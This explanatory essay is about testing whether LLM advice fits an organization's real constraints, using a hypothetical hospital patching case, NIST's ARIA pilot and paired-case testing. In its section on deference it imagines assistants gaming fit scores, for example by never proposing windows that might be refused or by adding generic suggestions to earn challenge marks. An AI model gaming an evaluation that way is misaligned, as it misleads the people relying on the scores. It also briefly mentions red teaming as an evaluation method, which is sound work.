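# Testing Whether AI Advice Fits the Organization That Must Act on It

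## How correct advice can be wrong for an organization

Hospitals, companies and public agencies ask AI systems which software flaw to fix first, which treatment to start, or how to respond to a break-in. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chat assistants. People who test them usually measure correctness, which is whether advice agrees with facts, guidelines or an answer key that don't depend on the organization. An organization that plans to act on the advice also needs it to fit, meaning that the organization could carry it out, and would be right to, given its constraints. Constraints are limits on what the organization can do, such as the staff on shift, permitted downtime, stock, budget, the law, or the people who must agree. They are part of the deployment context, which is the organization, people, workflow, resources and rules surrounding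 whoever will act on the advice.

A hypothetical hospital runs a server that sends dose settings to the infusion pumps on its wards. One afternoon, an AI assistant flags a critical flaw in the server's software and advises the hospital to install the patch within 24 hours. The assistant has the severity right, and any security manual would set a similar deadline. But the patch needs a reboot, which takes a ward's system offline while nurses set the pumps by hand. No engineer works the night shift, and the head of nursing, who decides when engineers may take clinical systems down, has not approved a maintenance window.

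The hospital has a staffing problem, an uptime problem and a political problem, and solving one leaves the other two unsolved. A night engineer could do the reboot, but the ward would still lose its system. A spare server would keep the ward running, but somebody would have to switch over to it, and the head of nursing would still have to agree. Even with that agreement, the hospital would have no engineer on site at night. The constraints also interact, because the hospital has engineers during the day, when the ward is busiest, but nobody to restart the system at night, when the ward could spare it.

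Better advice for this hospital might be to limit the server's network connections to the pumps before the day engineers go home, then explain the risk to the head of nursing and ask for a two-hour window later in the week. This advice is no more correct about the flaw than the original, but the hospital can carry it out.

The definition includes "would be right to" because convenient advice doesn't always fit. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the head of nursing refuses out of habit, advice to wait for consent is easy to follow but bad, and the fitting advice may be to go over that person's head. Fit also doesn't excuse a false claim, such as telling the hospital that the flaw is minor because that would suit everybody's schedule.

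### Four causes of poor fit

Suppose the assistant insists on the 24-hour deadline. Perhaps nobody told it about the night shift, or it could have found out by asking but did not. It may have had the roster in its instructions and ignored it. Or the constraint that matters may be one that nobody at the hospital has written down. The bad advice looks the same in all four cases, but each case needs a different fix and a different test to find the fault.

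**Sometimes nobody told the model a relevant fact about the organization.** To test for this, the tester adds the fact to the prompt and sees whether the advice improves. Whoever scores the advice also needs the fact, or they will miss the failure. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put general health and money questions to three LLMs. They had another LLM rate the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once blind and once with a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the rater had the profile. For people at low risk, the blind score was, if anything, a little strict.

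The same researchers tried to fix this by adding one, three or five facts about the person to the prompt. Scores for the most vulnerable people rose to almost 4, still about a point below the blind rating. No human experts checked the LLM's ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found a similar effect in real conversations from four countries in the Global South. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without context were rated high-risk once the rater knew the user's profile.

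Something similar happens in companies, not just with individuals. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) reports experts' comments on software requirements that an LLM had proposed from workplace discussions. About 22% of the comments said that a proposal would work only with access to particular data or interfaces, and about 16% said that a proposal required more than the company's tools could do. The most common complaint, at about 49%, was a lack of technical detail, which often left the experts unable to tell whether an idea was feasible.

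**The model did not ask about a constraint.** A fixed set of questions and answers cannot expose this failure, because the model has nobody to ask. The test needs a conversation partner who knows the constraint and reveals it when asked. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built at Oracle from the records of a real four-month project to develop a system that turns plain questions into database queries. An LLM played the customer, opened with a vague request, and answered follow-up questions from a sheet of 17 requirements. The score was based on how many of the requirements missing from the opening request appeared correctly in the model's final document.

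Overall, the 15 models recovered 60% of the facts left out of the opening request, and the best recovered just over 80%. Models that recovered less than half averaged 1.7 to 3.6 rounds of questions. More rounds did not always lead to better results, since Claude Opus 5.5 did as well with 5.5 rounds as Claude Opus 5 did with 9. A more detailed opening request did not reliably help either. Of the 14 facts that every version of the request withheld, Claude models recovered 71.4% after the vaguest opening and 53.6% after the most detailed one, perhaps because a detailed brief looks complete. The scores are rough, since an LLM assigned them and a human audit agreed with 70.6% of its judgements about what a model had recovered. They also all come from one project.

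**The model was given the constraint but didn't apply it.** This cause is the easiest to test for, because a tester can state the constraint plainly and check whether the advice breaks it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) presents a related benchmark of 230 requests for personal advice, written for the study. In 65 of them, a hard fact, such as an eligibility cutoff, makes the obvious answer wrong, and the user shows no distress. Raters disregarded every sentence that was merely supportive and judged whether a complete answer remained. On those 65 requests, GPT-4o failed 30.8% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 never failed.

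That is real progress, but the failure rate is a narrow measure that counts replies offering reassurance instead of substance. A reply full of concrete steps could pass even if it overlooks the deal-breaker, so Ariel and Laban score attention to the constraint separately. Their test also stops after one message, and longer work gives a model more chances to lose information. In the Oracle project, the customer disclosed 4,122 facts over all the runs, and 874 of them (21.2%) never reached the final document. One run with Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the requirements but left out the response-time limits on which the delivery depended. Similarly, a patching plan could fit the hospital's budget, contracts and backup policy but still be unworkable because it needs an engineer at 3 a.m.

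**The constraint is not written down anywhere.** Everyone on the ward may know not to touch the pumps during an inspection week, even though nobody has written it down. There is then no text to add to the prompt, and asking the user helps only if the user knows the rule. Sometimes the organization has not decided at all. Liu and colleagues found six decisions that their customer had never made, including where the clock for measuring response time starts and stops. The AI should record such questions as open. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol raised several points that the customer had never specified and recorded them as undecided, much as an experienced engineer would.

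A simulation can only partly test for this, because someone had to list those six decisions before the simulated customer could be unsure about them. To find a constraint that no researcher has thought of, the tester needs a local expert, a practitioner who works in the setting, to read the advice or watch what happens when colleagues try to follow it.

### Contextual errors in medical AI

In medicine, a contextual error is advice that is sound in general but wrong in a particular case because it misses a relevant fact about the patient or setting. The term comes from research on human doctors by Weiner and colleagues, who separated the skill of classifying a disease from the skill of applying what one knows about the patient's life. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* gives the example of a diabetic patient whose blood sugar is climbing. A doctor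 who knows the disease can tell what high glucose means, but it takes a different kind of inquiry to discover that the patient's caregiver has fallen ill.

Marinka Zitnik of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026) and its fuller preprint, *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025). They blame the way developers train medical models. A model trained in one hospital, region or population often does worse in another, and many models learn from general medical literature and exam-style questions, which leave out much of the complexity of real care.

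Their examples concern specialty, geography and the patient's circumstances. In the first, a patient with a rare disease has both neurological and lung symptoms and is referred to a neurologist and a pulmonologist. Each specialist considers the common diseases of one organ system, and both miss the single disease causing all the symptoms. In the second, an international team designs a score computed from patients' medical data. The score can be misleading unless the team calibrates it to local disease rates and care. For example, a well-adapted model might recommend a hospital stay where follow-up visits are hard to get. In the third, a patient who never acted on a referral to a cancer specialist arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms. Reminding the patient to book the appointment is medically right but useless if the clinic is far away and the patient has no transport, no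 childcare and no way to take time off work.

Li and colleagues propose remedies in data, models and evaluation. Developers should collect data that show how care varies, including regional records and conversations between patients and different kinds of staff. Models should be capable of "context switching", or adjusting their reasoning to the specialty, place or available information without retraining. Evaluators should test models across settings, using measures chosen with local experts, such as whether advice follows regional practice or whether referred patients attend their appointments.

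The article presents an argument and a roadmap. It does not measure how often contextual errors occur or report a trial of context switching. Its remedies work best on causes that lie within the model. Even a model that adapts perfectly to context has to receive that context, and the patient's lack of childcare may not be in any record. For that patient, the article suggests a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and shares its conversations with the medical team. This suggestion fits the organization only if someone on the team has time to read those conversations.

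### What happens if someone follows the advice

In *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a New York University research group that studies security advice proposes centring evaluation on the question "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" The group calls for judging the quality of outcomes instead of the quality of answers. Its cases include technology-facilitated abuse, where a partner uses phones, accounts or home devices to spy on or control someone. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs recommended secure Wi-Fi to people who share the network with their abuser.

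At a hospital, advice to patch a server within 24 hours could have several outcomes. An engineer might reboot the server at midnight without warning a ward, which then loses its system. The head of nursing might refuse the downtime, leaving the flaw open for a week while the security team believes it is being handled. Or the head of nursing might approve the downtime and all might go well. If the answer key reads "patch within 24 hours", the advice gets full marks in every case.

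A longer answer key would not solve this problem. The same advice can be right for a hospital with a spare server and a night engineer and wrong for a hospital without them, so the key would have to change with each organization and each new staff roster. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue more generally in *Contextual Evaluation of AI* that when a user's own context and goals determine much of what counts as correct, tests before deployment can only flag problems, so a good result is no reason for confidence. Their gold standard would be evaluation by users as they do their own tasks.

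The argument's main cases are summarizing documents and generating ideas, where taste and purpose matter a great deal, so it applies only in part to advice for organizations. A hospital has to choose an assistant before its staff have used it for a year, and the manager reading the advice at 11 p.m. may not know about the maintenance window either. Many constraints are also facts that an outsider can check. The roster shows whether an engineer is on shift tonight, and a test reboot shows how long the ward would be without its system. But an outsider cannot look up what the head of nursing would agree to, or whether the hospital ought to press the point.

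## Turning an organization's constraints into things that can be measured

Before anyone can test whether advice fits the hospital, someone has to write down what the hospital can and cannot do, including what the head of nursing would agree to. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for this that starts with what worries people in an organization and ends with a list of things an evaluator can observe. The procedure was written for organizations deciding whether to adopt an AI tool, a broader question than whether one piece of advice fits, but the same steps work for both.

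The procedure produces constructs, which are defined properties that an evaluation sets out to measure, such as rework or over-reliance. An evaluator can't observe over-reliance directly, but can count how often staff accept a recommendation without opening the file behind it, and use that count as an indicator. According to Holmes and colleagues, evaluators who skip the definition may blame the model for an effect of short staffing, or trust a number that no longer reflects what the organization cares about.

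### From a complaint to an indicator

The team first identifies who makes decisions, who uses the system, who is affected by it and who oversees it. It also establishes the system's purpose and operating limits, and collects internal documents and relevant regulation. For the pump server, the team would need the engineers' roster, the maintenance calendar, the contract with the pump manufacturer, the incident log and the names of everyone who can stop a reboot.

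The team then finds out what matters to people through interviews, workshops, surveys and document review, a step called elicitation. Most of what it hears will be complaints. An engineer says nobody is around to restart the server at night. A nurse says the ward learned about the last reboot when the pumps lost their connection.

In systematization, the team groups and filters these statements and turns them into defined constructs. Both complaints are about timing, but they need separate constructs rather than a single one called "feasibility", because one is about who is on shift and the other is about warning the ward, and advice can get one right and the other wrong. The definitions also have to be precise and neutral enough for two evaluators to read them the same way.

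The last activity is preliminary operationalization, which ties each construct to something observable. The team writes down a linking mechanism, a plausible path from what the AI system does to what happens in the organization. For example, the assistant sets a 24-hour deadline in the afternoon, the engineers go home at six, and the security manager has to choose between missing the deadline and asking a tired colleague to come back. The team identifies what to look for at each step and notes whether it can find the evidence in the model's outputs or has to watch people at work.

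All this goes into a Context Brief, a document that records the people involved, the likely uses, the constraints and norms, the decisions ahead, the suspected mechanisms and the open questions. At its core is a mapping from item to construct to indicator. For the hypothetical hospital, part of the mapping might look like this:

| Item (what someone said) | Construct | Indicator | Where to look |
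|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody is here to restart it at night." | Staffing: a qualified person is on shift for every step | Share of recommendations with a step outside the engineers' hours | The advice and the roster |
| "We found out when the pumps dropped off." | Notice: the ward hears about downtime in advance | Share of recommendations that include warning the ward | The advice |
| "She'll never sign that off." | Approval: the person with authority accepts the plan | Share of proposed maintenance windows that the head of nursing approves | Records kept after staff start using the assistant |

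The brief contains no final metrics or pass marks, so evaluators still have to choose them. Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, proposes a more formal record that uses two ontologies, or structured descriptions of the things in a domain and how they relate. One describes what evaluators will test and the other describes how they will test it, so that they can trace a failure to a particular point in the ontologies. Security teams already have a decision tree, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), that formally encodes context for one kind of decision.

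### The rail operator's hiring tool

Holmes and colleagues work through an invented case in which a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees is hiring controllers for its operations in 20 regions. The jobs are safety-critical, and the recruiters have many applications and little time. A vendor offers a tool that ranks the applicants, predicts how well each would do in the job, and includes a chatbot that human resources (HR) staff can ask about candidates.

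The evaluation team maps the existing hiring process, searches the operator's HR policies with the help of an LLM, and sketches where the tool would sit in the workflow. It interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. It also stages a mock-up in which selected HR staff work with the scores and chatbot replies under realistic conditions. The team turns four worries into constructs. Productivity covers whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and over-reliance covers whether staff rely on it and lose their skills. Accountability covers the fear that liability will shift to frontline workers, while fairness and equity covers who benefits and who takes on new risks.

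The sample brief covers over-reliance most fully. The constraints are a high volume of applications, time pressure, little visibility into how the tool ranks people, and a growing habit of trusting the top-ranked candidates. The suspected mechanism is that hurried screeners accept the ranking, and that a chatbot summary influences how they then see the candidate. The ranking may also reward the wrong skills for a job that consists largely of managing disruption. To find out, the evaluators would need to know how often screeners override the tool and in which direction, whether they read the summary or the application first, and whether anyone records the overrides. A benchmark of the model's ranking accuracy would not provide this information. If nobody records the overrides, the operator has to start a log before it can measure over-reliance.

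The case illustrates the method but does not validate it. No real operator used the brief, so there is no evidence that it would lead to a better decision than an ordinary procurement meeting. The case also does not show whether two teams studying the same operator would arrive at the same constructs. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that an invented case cannot capture the politics and history of a real organization, and they call for trials under real limits on time, staff and money.

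The method comes from the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. The four worries in the rail case come almost word for word from the forum's white paper, Schwartz and Waters (2026), *Real-World AI Evaluation*. FRAME starts from the premise that people differ widely in how they phrase requests, interpret answers and work around AI tools. Waters calls this variation "user entropy". In FRAME's view, benchmarks treat it as noise, although it is what managers most need to know about. The forum is building a "testing sandbox", in which large remote panels carry out tasks with commercial AI systems and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned the systems. A "metrics hub" is meant to turn the results into indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience.

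Sharing these trials would save each organization from having to build its own. A hospital could learn from them, for instance, that people under time pressure often skip a certain kind of warning. But a remote panel working on stand-in tasks knows nothing about the hospital's night roster or its head of nursing, so the hospital would still have to supply its own constraints.

### Constraints that nobody has written down

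An LLM can extract constraints from written rosters, contracts, budgets, approval rules and regulations. Holmes and colleagues suggest using one to summarize policies and logs and to propose topics for discussion. They think uncovering tacit knowledge, such as incentives, informal workarounds and time pressure, usually requires talking to people. Documents can also be wrong. Reviews they cite found that AI documentation was often incomplete, inaccurate or out of date, and a roster may likewise list an on-call engineer who moved to another site months ago.

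If the team asks "Who approves downtime?", it will probably get the answer in the policy. Asking an engineer to go through the last three late patches day by day is more likely to reveal who held them up and why. The team can then ask what the security manager is judged on. If it is the number of patches installed on time, and the head of nursing is judged on interruptions to care, their incentives conflict, and explaining the flaw will not change that.

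Workshops can bring out disagreements, because an engineer and a nurse who remember the same outage differently can correct each other. But a nurse may not want to contradict the head of nursing in front of colleagues, so it makes sense to interview people separately first and then present the pattern in their answers to the workshop without names. A mock-up can reveal habits that people don't think to mention. For example, if the team gives a security manager the assistant's advice and watches, it may see the manager immediately phone someone who isn't on the organization chart.

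For a political constraint, evaluators need to record more than that the head of nursing will refuse. They need to know who can block the plan, what reason they give, what would change their mind and who could overrule them. These details let evaluators distinguish advice that brings the head of nursing a workable proposal from advice that assumes her consent. But she will probably read the brief, so staff may soften an entry or leave it out. Holmes and colleagues list the effect of politics, incentives and culture on such briefs as a topic for further research.

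Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who evaluate the LLM products they build, in fields including healthcare, law and education. Thirteen described working to get colleagues to agree on what to evaluate, and ten described having to campaign for evaluation itself. A researcher at a case-management software company called a meeting to decide what to measure and found that designers, product managers and engineers were talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support the answer. The product managers understood it best, and it was the construct the group was "rejecting the least". Colleagues had dismissed relevance as too hard to measure.

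Agreement of this kind can leave fit out altogether, since advice grounded in the hospital's patching policy can still be unworkable.

Politics also affected what happened to the results. A designer of voice systems for vehicles said that early user studies mattered only as far as they helped the project compete for money inside the company. The case-management researcher asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product over bad groundedness scores, and nobody answered. The researcher suspected the company might ignore results it disliked. Of the 19 practitioners, 17 struggled to turn results into improvements, though often for technical reasons, since they couldn't tell from a low score whether the fault lay in the prompt, the document search or the model.

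The interviews show that politics can influence both the choice of construct and the use of the score, but not how often this happens, because van der Maden and colleagues recruited their small sample through professional networks, social media and conferences. The interviewees also build AI products, and a hospital that receives advice may have different disagreements. Still, the unanswered question about withdrawing the product suggests an easy precaution. Before testing begins, the hospital could record who will act on each result and which result would stop the deployment. This could go in the Context Brief, which already has a place for decisions such as whether to go ahead after a pilot.

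### Combining different kinds of evidence in a tree

An evaluator who follows the brief collects several kinds of evidence, such as model outputs, expert labels and staff questionnaires. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed a way to combine such evidence in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program.

ARIA tests an application in three ways. In model testing, evaluators run a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task, continuing the conversation until they have what they need. Annotators then label the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers fill in questionnaires. NIST uses a measurement tree to combine the labels and answers into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx).

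Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, define the tree. Its leaves are the data. Every node above the leaves stands for a construct and has a summary function, such as the mean or the maximum, that computes its value from the nodes directly below. If node *n* has children *c₁* to *cₖ* and summary function *Fₙ*, its value is

v(n) = Fₙ(v(c₁), …, v(cₖ)).

The calculation runs from the leaves to the root, and anyone can follow a surprising score back down to the data that produced it.

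One of their small examples uses the data points 1, 3, 2 and 2. Suppose these are risk ratings, with higher numbers worse, that reviewers gave a piece of advice about the pump server. Two reviewers rated the staffing risk 1 and 3, and two rated the downtime risk 2 and 2. If every node takes the mean, staffing is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, downtime is 2, and the root is 2. If every node takes the maximum, staffing is 3, downtime is still 2, and the root is 3. If the evaluator uses means but puts the 1 under one construct and the 3, 2 and 2 under another, the constructs score 1 and 2.33, and the root is 1.67. The same four ratings can therefore yield 1.67, 2 or 3, depending on how the evaluator groups and combines them.

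When the tree measures fit, averaging across constraints can hide a broken one. A plan that scores 0 for risk on budget, contracts and backups but 10 on staffing averages 2.5, which looks safe. Taking the maximum gives 10, but then one harsh reviewer can determine the whole score. A reasonable compromise is to average the reviewers' scores within each constraint and then take the maximum across constraints.

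Greenberg and colleagues also prove that trees with the same structure and functions can be partially ordered if the values at each node are ordered. One tree ranks at or below another only if its value at every node is at or below the other's. Advice with a risk rating of 1 for staffing and 3 for downtime has the same mean as advice rated 3 and 1, but neither tree ranks below the other. A hospital with a spare server but no night engineer would want the first, and a hospital with a night engineer but no spare server would want the second.

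### What the ARIA pilot found

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, to which five organizations submitted seven applications. Each of the pilot's three scenarios stood in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, much as another system might have to protect private or dangerous information. Meal Planner tested whether the application followed a person's diet and preferences, as a proxy for failures of personalization. Pathfinder dealt with travel, where an application might confidently invent a route or landmark.

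Some of the fixed prompts included practical constraints. The Meal Planner prompts were requests for a July 4th cookout for under $50, then for eight people, then for someone with nut allergies. A Pathfinder prompt was a question about how the best way to travel would change if one of the friends used a wheelchair.

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 conversations. Even in these simple scenarios, they sometimes could not tell whether an application had broken a rule. Before calibration, they recorded 741 answers to that question, and 111 of them were "unable to determine". NIST's full pilot report gives example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk:

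| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score (the maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

For application A, the red-teaming conversations scored 3.52 based on annotators' labels and 2.24 based on the red teamers' own answers. The mean of the two, 2.88, is the overall score because it is higher than the scores from model testing and field testing. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task.

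The branches are more informative than the totals. Application C's 6.30 came entirely from the fixed prompts, while the answers from people who used it in field testing came to only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults the annotators caught, that the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The high scores also came from small samples. If the top of the tree averaged the three kinds of testing, application C's overall score would be 4.16.

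Application B's field testers gave it a risk score of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, but 0 for revealing spoilers, the one thing it had to avoid. The pilot used the median of their five questionnaire scores, 5.00, so the 0 had no effect on the overall score. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55. An organization that cares mainly about leaks should use the score for that question instead of the overall score.

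Because the pilot's scores have no uncertainty estimates, Greenberg and colleagues use the trees to describe applications rather than rank them. NIST is working on uncertainty estimates and on weighting some indicators more than others. In September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

### Robustness across settings and fit to one

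NIST defines contextual robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of functionality across a variety of real-world contexts and user expectations. Fit concerns a single context, so judging by fit can lead to a different choice than judging by robustness.

Suppose evaluators score the advice of two assistants at three hospitals from 0 to 10, where higher is now better. The first assistant scores 6 at all three. The second scores 9 at the two hospitals that have night engineers and 2 at the one that has none. The first is more robust because its worst score is 6 rather than 2, but the second has the higher average, at 6.7 against 6. A hospital with night engineers should choose the second assistant, and a hospital without them, like the one with the pump server, should choose the first. The choice depends on whether the hospital has engineers on shift at night, which neither the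 worst score nor the average shows.

Robustness is still worth measuring. A health ministry buying one assistant for a hundred hospitals needs to know how badly it performs at the worst of them, and a single hospital's constraints will change when someone resigns. But consistent performance can require different advice. To do equally well at all three hospitals, an assistant would have to recommend a night reboot at two and something else at the third.

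NIST does not present ARIA as a test for a particular deployment, and its *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using it for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that NIST sees a place for both generalizable and context-specific evaluation. Future versions of ARIA are to let agencies adjust the robustness scores to their own risk tolerance. That would change how much each failure counts, but the scores could measure fit only if the test scenarios also included the agency's own constraints.

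A separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer by describing a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) A hospital could also use ARIA's three kinds of testing with its own Context Brief. The fixed prompts would include the real roster, the red teamers would try to get the assistant to recommend downtime that nobody had approved, and the field testers would be the engineers and managers who work the late shift. In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas similarly plan field tests and red teaming within CIRCLE, the evaluation cycle that includes context specification.

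### Does scoring fit reward deference?

The constraints and norms in the rail operator's sample brief include the growing habit of trusting top-ranked candidates by default, which the brief also describes as a likely cause of bad hiring. An evaluator who assumed that every listed norm should be respected would give high marks to a tool that encouraged this habit. The hospital's brief has a similar problem with its approval rate, which an assistant could raise to 100% by never proposing a maintenance window that the head of nursing might refuse.

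Critics of fit as a measure can argue from these cases that it selects for assistants that go along with existing practice and with whoever holds power. The people who run an organization have the most influence over what counts as a constraint, evaluators score advice against those constraints, and buyers choose the model with the best score. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but those who bear the consequences may have had no part in writing the brief. Holmes and colleagues recommend involving people who stand to lose from the choice of criteria, and they list the candidates among the stakeholders in the rail case, but the sample brief names only HR screeners, the hiring manager and a representative of operations.

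By definition, advice fits only if the organization would also be right to follow it, which rules out the crudest forms of deference to the organization. But someone has to judge whether following the advice would be right, and a single score for fit will not show whether they judged well.

One reply is to give advice two scores. An action score would measure how close the advice comes to the best thing the organization can do within its constraints, and a challenge score would measure whether the advice identifies a constraint worth changing. For the pump server, advice to restrict the network connections tonight and ask for a two-hour window later in the week would score well on action. It would also score well on challenge if it pointed out that one person can block an urgent patch indefinitely and proposed that the hospital's leadership agree on an emergency procedure. An assistant would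 lose challenge marks if it merely avoided upsetting anybody, and action marks if it lectured the manager about staffing at 11 p.m.

An assistant could earn marks for challenging a constraint by ending every answer with a suggestion to hire a night engineer. To prevent this, evaluators would have to require it to name the particular constraint, the harm it does and the person who could change it. They would also need test cases in which every constraint is sound and challenging one loses marks.

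Some constraints look foolish but have good reasons behind them. For example, the head of nursing might refuse reboots because the last one wiped the dose settings on a ward full of patients. An assistant that called the refusal obstructive would be wrong, but it couldn't know this from a prompt that mentions only the refusal, so the test has to let it ask for the reason. Otherwise the challenge score rewards assistants for objecting without knowing whether the constraint is justified, which is no better than rewarding them for deferring to it.

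An order to break the law should not count as a constraint, even for tonight. Suppose attackers have stolen patient records and a director orders staff not to make the report the law requires. If evaluators treated that order as a constraint, the "best action within the constraints" would be to hide the theft effectively. Evaluators therefore have to sort the constraints before scoring any advice. Advice has to work around physical facts, such as having no engineer available tonight, and stay within the law. It can accept a manager's lawful decision for the moment while arguing against it, unless following the decision would put patients in serious danger.

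Adding the two scores would also be a mistake, because a perceptive remark about staffing would then make up for a plan nobody can carry out. A measurement tree can keep action and challenge as separate branches, and evaluators can report both without computing a total.

The hardest part is deciding who judges whether a constraint is worth changing. If the head of nursing writes the answer key, the challenge score becomes another measure of deference. Adding ward nurses, engineers, patients' representatives and an outside security expert would help, though they may disagree about how much downtime a ward should accept to close a security flaw. Evaluators should report that disagreement, since an average would hide it. Neither context specification nor the ARIA pilot includes a challenge score, so we don't know how often such judges would agree.

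The two scores guard well against deference when the brief records the questionable practice, because evaluators can then check whether the assistant challenged it. They offer much less protection when staff are afraid to mention the practice. If a hospital's nurses won't say that the veto is a problem, the brief will leave it out, and an assistant that never questions the veto will lose no marks.

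## Testing whether advice changes when the setting changes

Once a hospital has written down its constraints, a tester can use paired-case testing to see whether changing one of them changes the AI system's advice. The tester writes two versions of a case that differ only in one fact about the setting, gives both to the system, and compares the answers.

Both versions of the pump server case could describe the same critical flaw, a midnight maintenance window that the head of nursing has approved, and a spare server that keeps the ward running during the reboot. In one version, an engineer works until morning, so the right advice is to install the patch tonight. In the other, the last engineer goes home at six, so the right advice is to limit the server's network connections before six and move the window to the next day.

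Both versions need the approved window and the spare server, because a night engineer alone would not make the reboot possible. A tester who left them out but still expected a new answer when only the roster changed would mark good advice as wrong.

### Responsiveness and invariance

When the changed fact is a relevant constraint, the tester computes responsiveness, the share of pairs in which the advice changes correctly. When it is an irrelevant detail, such as the server's inventory number or a typing error in the manager's question, the tester computes invariance, the share of pairs in which the advice stays the same.

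responsiveness = pairs with the right advice in both versions ÷ all pairs in which the right advice changes

invariance = pairs with the same advice in both versions ÷ all pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail

Changed advice counts as responsive only if the change suits the setting. For example, an assistant that recommends a midnight reboot only when nobody is there to do it changes its advice in every pair, but its advice is always wrong.

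Scoring each prompt separately can hide a complete failure to adapt advice to the setting. If the right answer in each of 50 pairs is "patch tonight" for one version and "wait" for the other, an adviser that always says "patch tonight" gets 50 of the 100 prompts right but gets both versions right in none of the 50 pairs. The table compares this adviser with one that tosses a coin and one that reads the roster. It also includes 50 pairs whose two versions differ only in an irrelevant detail.

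| Adviser | Right on 100 prompts | Right on 50 relevant pairs | Unchanged on 50 irrelevant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "patch tonight" | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Follows the roster | 100 | 50 | 50 |

An adviser that never changes its answer has perfect invariance, so a tester who reported only invariance would rank it equal to an adviser that takes the roster into account.

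More generally, if an adviser answers a share *a* of the prompts correctly, the share of pairs it gets right is at most *a* and at least 2*a* − 1, or zero if that is negative. With 80 right answers out of 100, the 20 errors might fall in 10 pairs, leaving 40 of the 50 pairs right, or in 20 pairs, leaving 30. Responsiveness could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

A local expert has to write down the right action for each version before anyone sees the AI's answers. The tester also has to reduce each answer to the action it recommends, since two differently worded answers may both recommend that the hospital wait. LLMs can answer the same prompt differently, so the tester should run each version several times. If an assistant's recommendation changes in a fifth of the repeats, a single change between versions is weak evidence that the setting caused it.

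### Actors with scripted complications

Saul Weiner and colleagues used this approach on human doctors in a 2010 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Between April 2007 and April 2009, actors posing as patients made 399 unannounced visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee and recorded the conversations (Moyer, 2010, *Patients' life circumstances an important factor in care*). The actors played four cases, each in four versions: one uncomplicated, one with a biomedical complication, one with a contextual complication, and one with both.

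*Uncharted territory*, a later analysis of the same visits by Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues, describes a case in which the patient's asthma was getting worse. The biomedical complication was reflux disease, and the contextual complication was that the patient could not afford the inhaler. In every version, the actor dropped a hint of each kind, such as mentioning wheezing at night or saying that life had been tough since they lost their job. The versions differed in how the actor replied if the doctor followed up. A doctor who asked about the job might learn that the patient could no longer pay for the inhaler, or that money was not the problem. The recordings and the doctors' notes therefore showed whether a doctor had failed to ask about a constraint or had asked and then ignored the answer.

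The doctors followed up on 63% of the biomedical hints and 51% of the contextual ones. Weiner told Moyer that they often responded to the remark about the lost job with sympathy when they needed to ask how it had been tough. Doctors usually had to ask in order to make a good plan, but asking did not guarantee one.

| Version of the case | Visits with an error-free treatment plan |
|---|---|
| Uncomplicated | 73% |
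| Biomedical complication | 38% |
| Contextual complication | 22% |
| Both complications | 9% |

Each doctor saw only one version of the asthma case, because a doctor who had already met the patient would recognize the case. The design therefore could not produce a responsiveness score for each doctor. But if the same doctors had seen both the uncomplicated version and the one with the contextual complication, and had performed at these rates, they would have been right on both in at most 22% of pairs. Testers can give an LLM each version in a separate session, which keeps the first version from affecting its answer to the second.

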